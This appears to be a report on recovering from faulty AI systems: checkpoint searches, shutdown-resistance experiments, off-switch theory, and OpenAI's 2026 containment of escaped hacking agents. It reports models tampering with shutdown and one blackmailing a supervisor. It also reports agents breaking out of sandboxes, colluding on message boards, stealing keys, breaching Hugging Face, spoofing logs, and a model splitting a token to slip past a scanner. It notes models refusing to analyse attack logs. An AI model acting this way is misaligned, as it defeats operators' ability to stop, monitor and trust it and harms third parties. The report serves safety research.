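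A fault that disappears and returns can mislead the search even if every test is accurate. If the fault appears in checkpoint 20, vanishes from 30 to 35 and then comes back, checkpoint 32 tests clean and the search skips all earlier checkpoints. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) reports similar reversals in small networks, whose test accuracy rose above 95 per cent and fell below it again much later. A late checkpoint could therefore look like an early one in a single test. Testing a few checkpoints on either side of the one the search identifies, and some from much earlier, makes such a mistake less likely.

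Developers can reduce the need for a search by testing checkpoints as they save them. *SCOUT* (2026), a system for detecting hardware errors in training, keeps a verified checkpoint alongside newer ones that it hasn't fully checked, and returns to the verified one after a confirmed error. A developer could similarly keep the last checkpoint that passed a full behavioural audit until a later one passes. This safeguard would be weaker, because no behavioural audit can rule out a trigger that nobody has thought to test, whereas repeating a calculation can show whether the hardware made an error.

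## Stopping a running system: shutdown experiments and the theory behind them

While a developer searches for a sound checkpoint, the faulty version may still be running and doing damage, so someone has to stop it. This is simple if the system can't interfere with the stop command. But an agent with tools sometimes can, and in experiments since 2025 some agents have interfered with it.

### Four ways to stop an agent

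Suppose an agent is moving 10,000 customer records from an old database to a new one, in batches of 500. It copies each batch, checks the copy, and then deletes the originals. The operator notices that the agent is garbling addresses and stops it when it has finished eleven batches and copied half of the twelfth. There are then 5,500 records only in the new database, 4,250 only in the old one, and 250 in both.

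| Kind of stop | What happens | What it preserves | Main risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | The harness stops calling the model and freezes the agent's programs | The context, the programs' memory and the agent's place in the task | Frozen programs may keep parts of the database locked, and commands already sent to other machines still run |
| Orderly shutdown | The agent finishes or reverses the current batch, records its progress and exits | Consistent data and a record of what remains to do | The faulty agent gets more time and has to carry out the last steps correctly |
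| Immediate termination | The operating system ends the programs, or the operator switches off the machine | Whatever the agent had already saved | The working context disappears and the batch stays half copied |
| Deletion | The operator erases the agent's session or the model's weights | Nothing that was erased, unless another copy exists | The evidence disappears, and the databases are still in disorder |

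The best choice depends on the fault. An orderly shutdown would be right if the operator only needed the machine for something else, but here it could garble another 250 addresses. A pause lets the operator examine the agent before deciding, though customers may change their details in the meantime. Immediate termination does less harm if the agent handles each batch as a single database transaction, because the database then discards the unfinished half. Otherwise, a restarted agent might copy the same 250 records twice.

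### Palisade's shutdown experiments

Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, described its first experiments in *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (2025). Each model had to solve a series of simple maths problems on a computer. Partway through, a message announced that the computer would shut down, which would leave the remaining problems unsolved. Some models tampered with the shutdown mechanism and carried on. OpenAI's o3 did so in 79 of the first 100 runs.

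Palisade then told the models to "allow yourself to be shut down". Three models, all from OpenAI's reasoning series, still interfered in some runs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied with this instruction, and Grok 3, Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus never resisted without it.

Some readers objected that the instructions conflicted, since a model can't finish its problems after the computer shuts down. Palisade therefore tried clearer wordings, the strongest of which said that allowing shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction". These reduced the interference but did not always end it. Codex-mini prevented shutdown in 47 per cent of tests despite being told to allow it even if the task was unfinished.

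Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade later tested thirteen models in a study dated September 13, 2025 (Live Science, *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*). Thorstad (2026) summarises the results in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. When the user's prompt told them to comply, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was 67 per cent when the prompt explained that shutdown took priority over the current task, and 2 per cent with the strongest wording.

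Thorstad doubts that we can learn much about catastrophic risk from this study. It used a single task, no run involved serious harm, and under clear instructions the problem occurred mostly in one of the thirteen models. These are good reasons not to generalise from the percentages, but they are less reassuring to an operator whose system is already malfunctioning, because they may not have given it the right instruction beforehand.

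### Conflicting instructions or self-preservation?

Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a simpler explanation in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* (2025). They argue that the models were trying to complete what looked like their main task and didn't know which instruction took priority. They rebuilt Palisade's test for Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran each version 1,000 times. A run counted as compliant only if the model immediately asked for the next problem, which would trigger the shutdown. A model that first tried to save its results therefore failed, so the compliance rates are not comparable with Palisade's.

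| What the researchers told the model | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| It may receive a shutdown message and must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes precedence over everything else, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it after it has been wiped | 100% |
| To shut down only after finishing the maths problems | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs of each of the last three versions. If the models had been protecting themselves, the threat of replacement should have made them resist more. Gemini's written reasoning also suggested confusion. In the version with the advance warning, the reasoning in 89 per cent of its non-compliant runs included speculation about whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

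The researchers don't claim that their wording will work elsewhere, and even with no failures in 500 runs, the true failure rate could be as high as about 0.6 per cent. They consider the behaviour a real concern because unclear instructions can cause accidents, but they think this test is a poor way to look for a survival drive.

Palisade replied that it also thought the models were mainly trying to finish their task. It had listed self-preservation as one hypothesis, but said it had never blamed a survival drive and did not find it a good explanation. But in its own tests, a similar instruction had not eliminated resistance in every model. It added that a long enough search can find a prompt that removes almost any particular behaviour, so one successful prompt doesn't explain why the behaviour arose.

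A critic commenting on the DeepMind post made a stronger objection, arguing that avoiding shutdown to finish a task is exactly what safety researchers had predicted, because almost any goal is harder to reach once the system is off. An explicit instruction may remove this behaviour, the critic said, but developers can't write one for every harmful shortcut. One of the DeepMind researchers answered that goals given in a prompt are much less worrying than goals a model carries from one task to the next, because the operator can add constraints to the prompt. The two disagreed mainly about whether such constraints will keep working as models improve.

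The drive to complete a task doesn't explain the behavior in every experiment. In an Anthropic test that Thorstad describes, Claude 4 read fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and it threatened to reveal the affair. Most of the models tested still resorted to blackmail when Anthropic gave them no goal and told them their replacement had the same priorities. Anthropic suspected the cause was a mixture of self-preservation, faulty reasoning and distrust of the scenario.

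The cause matters less to the operator than how much compliance varied with wording. A faulty system may also have lost its instructions, for instance when the harness condensed a long conversation.

### Results for current models

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) ran the fullest recent test. They inserted stop requests into recorded agent sessions and observed how models responded. The sessions came from two sets of software tasks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and from SWE-chat, a collection of developers' real conversations with coding agents. They tested seven models on 150 sessions, with six kinds of request at ten positions in each session, for a total of 63,000 tests.

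A model could stop, postpone stopping, refuse, or ask the harness to check whether the request carried the operator's digital signature. On average, the models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 per cent on SWE-chat. The researchers also ran tests without signatures. In other tests, they hid a false stop request in a file or query result that the model read during its task, and the right response was to ignore it.

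| Model | Did not stop on Terminal-Bench, signature check available | Did not stop, no signature check | Obeyed a false request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

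Without signatures, a model that readily obeys the operator may also obey an attacker. Gemini rarely ignored a genuine request but obeyed most of the false ones. Qwen ignored all the false requests and almost half of the genuine ones. The signature check probably explains much of the improvement in the first column, though those tests also named a trusted operator and reminded the model that it could check signatures.

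In 60.8 per cent of the failures on SWE-chat, the model kept working after the harness had confirmed the signature. Kimi checked one request and then postponed the shutdown because "the task fix is complete and unsubmitted". In another test, it treated a warning about its token budget as a reason to hurry. On both benchmarks, most models that failed to comply issued further task commands without refusing or asking for a delay, so an operator watching only for refusals would miss most failures.

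Even a low rate of ignoring stop requests matters when an operator runs many agents. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate on Terminal-Bench was 0.3 per cent. If 1,000 agents each had that chance of ignoring a request, about three would keep running on average. The chance that all of them stopped would be about 5 per cent if their failures were independent.

Biyani and colleagues blocked the models' commands and measured only what the models tried to do. They did not test whether a model would try to prevent the operator from sending the request, or whether it would resist because of a harmful goal learned in training. Other AI systems judged the benchmark tests easy to recognise as tests, and recognising them may have made the models more compliant. The SWE-chat tests looked much more like real use.

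### How interruptions can teach a system to avoid them

Palisade suggests that the resistance it observed may come from reinforcement learning, in which models learn to get around obstacles to their objectives. A shutdown can become such an obstacle if it reduces the system's reward. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, someone switches the robot off and carries it inside, so it receives nothing. Outdoor work therefore earns 0.5 on average, ignoring the walk outside, and the robot learns to stay indoors even though its owner wants the boxes brought in.

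The owner wanted only to keep the robot dry, but each interruption also changed what the robot learned about the job. If the robot could disable its off switch, outdoor work would again earn a reward of 1, so it might learn to disable the switch. Deleting interrupted runs from the training data may not help, because the remaining runs can be a biased sample of the task.

Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it eventually learns to behave as though nobody will interrupt it again. They model an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour. When the operator presses a button, the agent follows a fixed rule such as "stand still". Whether interruptions distort what the agent learns depends on its learning algorithm.

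Two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, both keep an estimate of the future reward that follows each action in each situation. After every action, they move the estimate towards a target:

- Q-learning: reward + γ × the estimate for the best action available next
- Sarsa: reward + γ × the estimate for the action the agent actually takes next

The factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose it is 0.9 and each job ends after one box. Going outside earns nothing by itself, but once the robot is outside, carrying a box is worth 1 and standing still is worth 0. For Q-learning, the target for going outside is always 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, because it uses the value of the best action, carrying a box, even when the operator forces the robot to stand still. For Sarsa, the target is 0.9 on dry days and 0 on wet days, which averages 0.45. Sorting is worth 0.6, so the robot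 trained with Q-learning keeps going outside and the one trained with Sarsa stays in.

Sarsa needs only a small change to become safely interruptible. When the operator forces an action, the modified algorithm calculates its target from an action that the robot's own policy would have chosen.

The proof has conditions that limit its use in an emergency. The agent has to keep trying every action in every situation, so the button must sometimes have no effect early in training, and its reliability approaches 100 per cent only over time. The operator must also have given the agent a correct reward. Orseau and Armstrong don't know whether all algorithms can be made safely interruptible. They leave the question open for policy-search methods, which reinforcement learning for language models generally uses.

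They also leave to future work the case where an agent has advance notice of a stop. For example, an agent that expects to be stopped at 2 a.m. should accept the stop and also prepare its current tasks for it, as in an orderly shutdown. They think this case may need a completely different solution.

### The off-switch game

Safe interruptibility concerns what an agent learns from past stops, but an agent that plans ahead can also predict future ones. Thorstad discusses a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley that, under six assumptions, an agent will reliably try to prevent anyone from pressing its shutdown button if it prefers what it expects to happen when nobody does. Thorstad's objection to a related argument is that an agent may also have goals, such as respecting people's preferences, that can outweigh its reasons to keep running.

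*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows how a machine could accept being switched off because it tries to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. The machine can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide.

Suppose the machine is deciding whether to delete some old files. It estimates a 70 per cent chance that deleting them would be worth 10 points to the owner and a 30 per cent chance that it would be worth minus 20.

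- If it deletes the files at once, the expected value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1.
- If it switches itself off, the value is 0.
- If it asks, and the owner always decides correctly, the value is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7.

The machine gains 6 points by asking instead of acting at once, because the owner switches it off exactly when deletion would do harm. It has no reason to disable the switch, since it would lose useful information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person is perfectly rational, a machine never loses by asking, and that it gains whenever it thinks the action could be either good or bad.

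People make mistakes, however. If the owner decides wrongly in a tenth of cases, asking is worth 0.7 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.3 × 0.1 × 20 = 5.7 points, still far more than the 1 point expected from deleting the files at once. But a machine that is 99 per cent sure the files are worthless expects 9.7 points from deleting them at once and about 8.9 from asking the same owner, so by its own estimate it should bypass the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any beliefs the machine may have and any pattern of human error.

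A less certain machine has a stronger incentive to ask, but too much uncertainty makes it less useful. The model also assumes that the machine can learn about the person's wishes only through the switch. A machine with another source of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know and then decide on its own.

### What goes wrong when the machine's model is faulty

The off-switch game is based on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a general approach in which a machine learns a person's goals by observing that person. The game assumes that the machine correctly understands what it is uncertain about. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) drops this assumption.

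In Carey's example, a machine can take a safe action worth 1 point or a risky one. The risky action is worth 2 points in half of cases and −50 in the other half, and only the person knows which case applies. Carey supposes a 10 per cent chance that a programmer has made a sign error, so that the machine calculates +54 where the true value is −50.

| | True value of the risky action | Value calculated by the faulty machine |
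|---|---|---|
| Favourable case | 2 | 2 |
| Unfavourable case | −50 | 54 |

When the person tells a sound machine to stop, it infers that the unfavourable case probably applies and obeys. The faulty machine can make the same inference, but it then expects 54 points and carries on. More information doesn't change the faulty machine's choice, because it calculates that the risky action beats the safe one in both cases.

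The sign error and the unfavourable case coincide 5 per cent of the time, which subtracts 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 points from the average. Even if every other outcome scored the maximum of 2, the average would be −0.6, with or without an off switch that the machine may ignore.

Carey then makes the machine stop whenever the person orders it to, regardless of what it calculates. The person tells it to take the safe action and stops it if it starts the risky one. A sound machine earns 1 point and a faulty one earns 0, so the average is 0.9.

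This works only if the faulty machine can't avoid the situation in which the switch works. If it can, it does, and the loss is 50 again. Rewarding the machine for shutting down creates another problem, because a sound machine will then shut itself down too. Carey also tries giving the machine the same reward for shutting down as for continuing. Its behavior then depends on small differences in reward. It leaves the switch alone if avoiding it would lose slightly more reward than it gains, but it avoids the switch if it can reuse the switch's parts for a tiny net gain.

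Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left the study of such errors in the machine's model to future work. These errors are the central case for recovery, since an operator needs the off switch most when something in the system is wrong. Carey invented the sign error as an example, but he argues that other errors can have the same effect, such as wrong starting assumptions or confusing two different actions.

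### A stop that needs no cooperation

Carey concludes that a stop mechanism should be a small, simple module that engineers can verify and that works even if the rest of the system contains serious errors. The system should also have no incentive to remove it. For a language-model agent, engineers can achieve much of this by denying the agent access to the mechanism. In Palisade's experiments, the models had enough access to the computer to tamper with its shutdown mechanism. If the mechanism had been on a separate machine they could not control, their reasons for resisting would have mattered much less.

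In the tests by Biyani and colleagues, the harness checked the signature but let the model decide whether to stop. A harness can instead stop the agent itself if the signature is valid. It should not leave that step to another model either, because Fortune (2026) reports on University of California research in which AI models acted to protect other models from shutdown.

Even an external stop can't recall commands that other machines have already received, and it stops only the copies of the agent that the operator knows about. The second limit is a serious problem once agents have broken out of their test environment, as OpenAI's did in July 2026.

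In the database example, the operator can ask the agent for an orderly shutdown if the fault is harmless. If the agent is garbling addresses, the operator should first revoke its write access to both databases, which works whether or not the agent cooperates. The operator can then freeze the agent, save its session and the database logs as evidence, and end its programs. An ordinary script can remove the 250 duplicate records from the new database, so nobody has to run the agent again.

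## Containing misbehaving agents: OpenAI's two responses in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI had to contain hundreds of agents that were exchanging passwords and attack tools through a server in its own research network. It first rebuilt the server and restarted the tests, and agents were back on the internet within about a day. Two weeks later it also stopped the tests and locked away the model. By then the agents had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

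### How the agents got out

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model must use a given flaw to break into software and retrieve a short piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full abilities, so it ran them without the safeguards it puts on its products. Each agent worked in a sandbox without direct internet access, but all of them could reach a shared server running Artifactory, a program that supplied software packages. That server could download from the internet, so it connected the sandboxes to the internet as well as to each other.

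OpenAI's August 26 technical report traces the misuse to training runs in May. An agent that needed a missing file left a note on the server asking other agents for it. Others found the note and added their own, turning the server into a message board. On May 26, agents first got the server to contact outside websites for them. A month later, they had administrator rights on the server.

Most of the activity in July came from an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol. Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198.

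OpenAI let two researchers from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research study the agents' records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board between July 8 and 13. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

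Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. Most didn't rely on this method, because they had read about ExploitGym online and expected its scorer to check how they had obtained the flags. They searched Hugging Face mainly for information about the scorer. In a sample of 100 agents, about 60 were mainly after this information, while about 30 wanted solutions or other agents' records, though the researchers had no time to check that classification closely. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how flags were obtained, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

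### A rebuilt server

OpenAI had an early chance to stop this. On June 27, a security tool flagged a scan of the research network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run that was using the server as a message board and a route to other machines. On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop, and it continued.

A week later, the agents' traffic overloaded the server, and it failed late on July 4. While restoring it on July 5, engineers found an unauthorised account and discovered that programs had been added that let agents run commands on the server. Later that day they took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. They removed the password that all the agents shared, blocked the functions with the known flaw and restricted the kinds of request agents could make. A rebuilt server was online at 01:16 UTC on July 6, less than five and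 a half hours after OpenAI opened a security incident.

Evaluations of the models' hacking abilities resumed on July 7. At 00:06 UTC on July 8, agents reached the public internet through the rebuilt server, and that afternoon they began to set up a new message board. Its messages were the names of folders, whereas the old messages had been files on the server.

OpenAI's two accounts date the rebuild differently. The technical report gives July 6, as do Wijk and colleagues. The timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists it under July 8, though this may only mean that all the repairs were complete by then. The earlier date is better supported, because the technical report gives an exact time and records three failed attempts to reach outside addresses through the new server later on July 6. Those failures showed that some requests no longer worked, but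 did not test routes the engineers were unaware of.

The repair lasted almost 47 hours if the rebuild was on July 6, but hardly any time if it was on July 8. Whichever date is right, the agents in the evaluations needed at most about a day to defeat the repair, because the evaluations resumed only on July 7.

### Why the agents came back

The engineers had cleaned the server, but OpenAI restarted the evaluations with the same model. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI had begun training that model on June 11, when the first message board was already in use. In training, some agents had earned rewards by getting around broken tasks in ways OpenAI had not intended. OpenAI later reviewed one of the model's training runs and found that agents probed the surrounding systems more often as training went on, and that serious cases of unauthorised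 communication, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

Wiping the server erased the messages but left this behaviour in the weights. The agents also didn't need to remember the old method. The agent that started the main message board on July 8 had found that it could create folders on the server. About seven hours later, after concluding that its task was impossible, it put a request for help in a folder's name. It didn't know that other agents had started a separate board about five hours earlier. Training had probably given the model a general tendency to look for such channels, so blocking the old one could not have been enough.

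OpenAI's evidence does not show how much of the behaviour came from training. The company did not compare the model with one trained the same way but without access to a message board, and the question was outside the scope of the METR and Redwood investigation. The behaviour also depended heavily on the harness and system prompt. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI ran ExploitGym with the ones from its products, and the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. The July evaluations had used a much simpler prompt.

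The restart therefore brought back the same model with the same weak instructions, many of the same impossible tasks and a server that all the agents still shared. It also involved at least tens of thousands of agents, which made a new escape much more likely. If each of 10,000 agents has an independent one in 1,000 chance of finding a way out, the chance that none of them does is about one in 22,000. Once the agents have a message board, an agent that finds a way out can share it with all the others.

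The people who repaired the server didn't know everything that others at OpenAI knew. In late May, an internal team had seen an agent using the message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. The responders of June 27 also knew about the board. But according to OpenAI, neither its existence nor its significance was apparent to the leaders of the July 5 response. To them, the incident looked like a break-in on one server, and blocking the flaw and rebuilding the machine is a sensible response to that. If they had known that agents had been doing this since May, in several training runs, they would have had a reason to suspect the model.

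OpenAI concedes in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In its shorter account, published the same day, it says they "should have" done so.

### Hugging Face shuts the agents out

On July 10, an agent found Hugging Face users' passwords that were already exposed on the internet, and shared them on the board. The next morning, agents obtained secret data from Hugging Face's servers, and that afternoon they ran their first command on one. In under 13 hours, they went from that one server to administrator-level access on several groups of machines. By July 13, they had run commands on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

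Much of the attack ended before anyone deliberately stopped it. At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped running at the same time. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process ended them but could not identify it, and if it was an ordinary technical failure, OpenAI was lucky.

Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents on July 13. It also contacted Modal, a cloud company, because the agents were using a Modal customer's application as a base for the attack. Fortune (2026) reports that the attack did not compromise Modal's own infrastructure. The lockout worked without the agents' cooperation because their access depended on credentials and machines that other people controlled. One agent reported on the board that a credential had become invalid. Another took the error to mean that the service was overloaded and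 waited for it to recover.

Hugging Face then had to work out what the agents had done. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face first tried to analyse its logs with Anthropic's Fable 5 and an older Opus model, but both refused because the logs contained real attack commands. The company switched to GLM 5.2, an openly available model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Safeguards meant to prevent hacking had therefore delayed a victim's investigation. A company that plans to use AI in an emergency should check beforehand that its chosen model will analyse such material.

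When Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16, it knew that AI agents were responsible but not whose they were. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* quotes the company's statement that the model behind the agents was "still not known". On July 17 OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether its own data was affected.

The two companies made the connection on July 20. OpenAI had found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored elsewhere, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials because the attacker had used them. It had also found the name of OpenAI's server in its own investigation.

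### From the alert to the locked weights

OpenAI had looked into its agents again because they had resumed attacking OpenAI's own network. On July 19, a security tool flagged unusual activity by accounts connected with the shared server. Responders took five hours and 34 minutes to begin stopping the ExploitGym runs, and the agents gained a good deal of access in that time.

| Time on July 19 (UTC) | Event |
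|---|---|
| 12:03 | The security tool raises the alert |
| 14:43 | Agents read 956 stored passwords and keys, including credentials for the security tool itself |
| 15:59 | Agents gain full control of a machine underneath the shared server |
| 16:48 | An agent creates a new administrator account |
| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the ExploitGym runs |

OpenAI's report does not explain what the responders did in those hours. They may have needed the time to trace the activity to an evaluation, since an alert about accounts doesn't identify the agents using them. They could have blocked the server's connections while they investigated, although this would have interrupted some legitimate research.

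Early on July 20, responders deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, shut down six of the agents' programs and disabled 311 storage areas that served as message boards. They then began rebuilding the whole group of machines, along with its database and storage. These measures went much further than those OpenAI had taken two weeks earlier.

| What OpenAI dealt with | From July 5 | From July 19 |
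|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | Paused a number of them, then resumed on July 7 | Stopped ExploitGym and blocked new runs |
| Shared server | Rebuilt it and blocked known flaws | Removed it from the research environment |
| Network | Restricted some requests | At first denied agents all outgoing connections |
| Research model | Kept using it | Stopped its training and use, and locked its weights |
| Models derived from it | No reported action | Stopped their training and use |

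Fully shutting down the model took much longer than stopping the evaluations. By July 23, staff reported that they had shut down everything that used this family of models and had locked the weights. On July 25, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it. On July 29, it found and shut down one more checkpoint from the family that had been receiving a little traffic, so the July 23 report had evidently been incomplete.

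Such omissions are easy to make because weights are easy to copy. A single training run can produce hundreds of checkpoints, and researchers may copy one for an experiment or train a new model from it. To quarantine a model, a developer needs a record of every copy and every descendant. It also has to decide what counts as a descendant. A model trained further from the same weights clearly does, and a model trained only on the faulty model's answers may also have picked up its behavior. Redwood Research had warned that less informative reasoning could spread this way.

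OpenAI moved the affected checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the copies from their original locations and began replacing the encryption keys. Quarantine prevents ordinary use but keeps the weights for later study.

### A key left for other agents

Containing the research model alone would not have been enough, because another model's agents had used what it left behind. Like many services, the shared server accepted digital passes that carried a valid signature, so anyone with the secret signing key could issue a pass with administrator rights. Agents had stolen that key on July 13 and left copies of the key material in a part of the server's storage that anyone could read without logging in. They also left the code for making passes.

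On July 19, agents from a different unreleased model found this material during a separate evaluation and used it to make themselves administrators. The model belonged to the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next major model, but differed in the later stages of its training. Its agents didn't have to repeat the theft because the leftover files contained everything they needed.

The obvious repairs don't end this kind of access. If responders delete a false administrator account, somebody with the signing key can issue a new pass. If they stop the agent that stole the key, another agent can retrieve it. They have to replace the key so that the server rejects all passes made with the old one, and clear the storage where copies may remain. OpenAI didn't replace the key on July 13 because nobody there knew about the theft.

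Ordinary messages also remained available to later agents. After July 13, a new group discovered the board and adopted a method of signing messages that earlier agents had developed to prevent impersonation. The agents' sandboxes occasionally reset, which returned an agent to an earlier state and removed its recent memory. Resets did not affect messages on the board, so some agents began to save copies of their notes there. *AgentRewind* deliberately carries notes across a rollback to help an agent avoid repeating a mistake, but here the saved notes helped agents continue behaviour that their operator would have wanted to end.

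Agents had stored some of the material outside OpenAI's network, in another user's account at a company that OpenAI doesn't name and in public datasets on Hugging Face. OpenAI had to save these files as evidence before removing them from public view. Removing them first would have destroyed some of the material that later linked the two investigations.

### What outsiders could check

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. Their report confirms much of what the agents did between July 7 and July 13, but their agreement with OpenAI excluded the quality of the company's response from their review. They also had no access to records of the later attack on OpenAI's own network. Almost all public information about the two responses therefore comes from OpenAI.

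OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the investigators' report. The investigators say that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions, and they praise its staff for answering questions and supplying more data on request. A reader commenting on the forum version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, blamed OpenAI for setting restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The criticism is fair with regard to OpenAI's responses, since an outsider could have asked why the June 27 run continued.

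The quarantine limited the investigation. Wijk and colleagues could not question the research model, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved and reproduce its behaviour in similar situations. That would help show whether the weights, the prompt or the impossible tasks mattered most. A developer could allow this by building machines with no connection to any other system and running a copy on them. Keeping the model switched off was safer while OpenAI was still finding holes in its network.

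The agents had also interfered with some of the evidence. They tried to make their flags look legitimate by running one command while the record displayed another. Wijk and colleagues found such false entries in about 7 per cent of the records, all of them small tests. In one, the record showed a command that should have printed "REAL", but the output was "SPOOFTEST".

OpenAI's technical report, however, says that none of the attempts OpenAI observed affected the logs its graders and monitors receive. Both statements could be true if the agents never edited the stored logs but fed false information into them as they worked. An investigator would still be misled about which command the computer had run. Records from outside the sandbox, such as network logs, are a useful check because an agent has to break into another system to falsify them. On July 19, though, agents had got far enough into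 OpenAI's network that they might have been able to reach some of those records too.

There were also far too many records for three people to read, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, for most of the analysis. They caught it making errors and sometimes adopting the point of view of the agents it was studying. They found no case of it lying, but were not confident they would have noticed one. Having another developer's model read the records too would have reduced the risk of missing a lie.

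### Would the new monitoring have prevented the attack?

Before the incident, OpenAI had monitors that read agents' reasoning, but it did not run them on these evaluations. The company claims that if its current, expanded system had been running in July, it would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

The claim's timing is plausible. Agents first extracted secret data from Hugging Face at 04:38 UTC on July 11, more than three days after they reached the internet and about 60 hours after they began setting up their message board. An agent posted the Hugging Face passwords only about 19 hours before the breach, so an alarm triggered by those alone would have come too late to support the claim. The monitor would have had to react to the board, the internet access or the attacks on the sandbox.

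It would have had plenty to react to, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. One noted that it was attacking Hugging Face with a leaked credential, "potentially outside intended scope". The agents worked hard to falsify the records of their actions, but Wijk and colleagues saw no interest in disguising their reasoning. A model that had learned in training to leave out such remarks would be harder to catch.

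OpenAI's evidence for the claim is weaker than an independent test would be. During its investigation, the company used lessons from the incident to improve how well its monitors detect this kind of behaviour. If the system in its retrospective test included those improvements, OpenAI tested it on the same incident it had used to tune it. The company has not published the system's false alarm rate or its performance on incidents it wasn't adjusted for. Wijk and colleagues did not check the claim, since they saw OpenAI's report only after publication.

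For an earlier alarm to help, someone would also have had to act on it. With a day's warning, OpenAI would have begun stopping the runs more than 18 hours before the breach, even if it had responded as slowly as it did on July 19. But on June 27, with two weeks' warning, its responders let the run continue even though they had correctly identified the message board.

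## Returning a model to use: OpenAI's pauses, response plans and the law

OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations on July 7, 2026, after repairing a server but without new evidence about the model. Several more times that year, it had to decide whether to restart something it had stopped. It usually described its repairs, but it did not publish beforehand the standard they had to meet.

### The model that kept trying

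In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. OpenAI had designed the model to work alone for very long periods and allowed limited, monitored internal use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on July 20, explains why the company then temporarily withdrew the model.

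Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they ran into a restriction, but this one often looked for a way around it. In one evaluation, it took part in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the contest's instructions asked for a submission on GitHub, a public site for code. The model followed the contest's instructions. It spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox that blocked its outside access, then published its method.

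OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen its method. Six later record-setting entries cited the submission, including one by Anthropic's Opus 4.7. The leak seems to have done no harm, but OpenAI could not undo it.

In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions from the server that ran an evaluation. A scanner blocked its first attempt because the command contained an authentication token, a secret string that gives a program access. The model then split the token in two, disguised the halves and had its program join them while running, so the scanner never received the complete token. Both its reasoning and its messages to the user stated that it was doing this to get past the scanner. A check on single actions could find each step acceptable because the purpose was clear only from the whole sequence.

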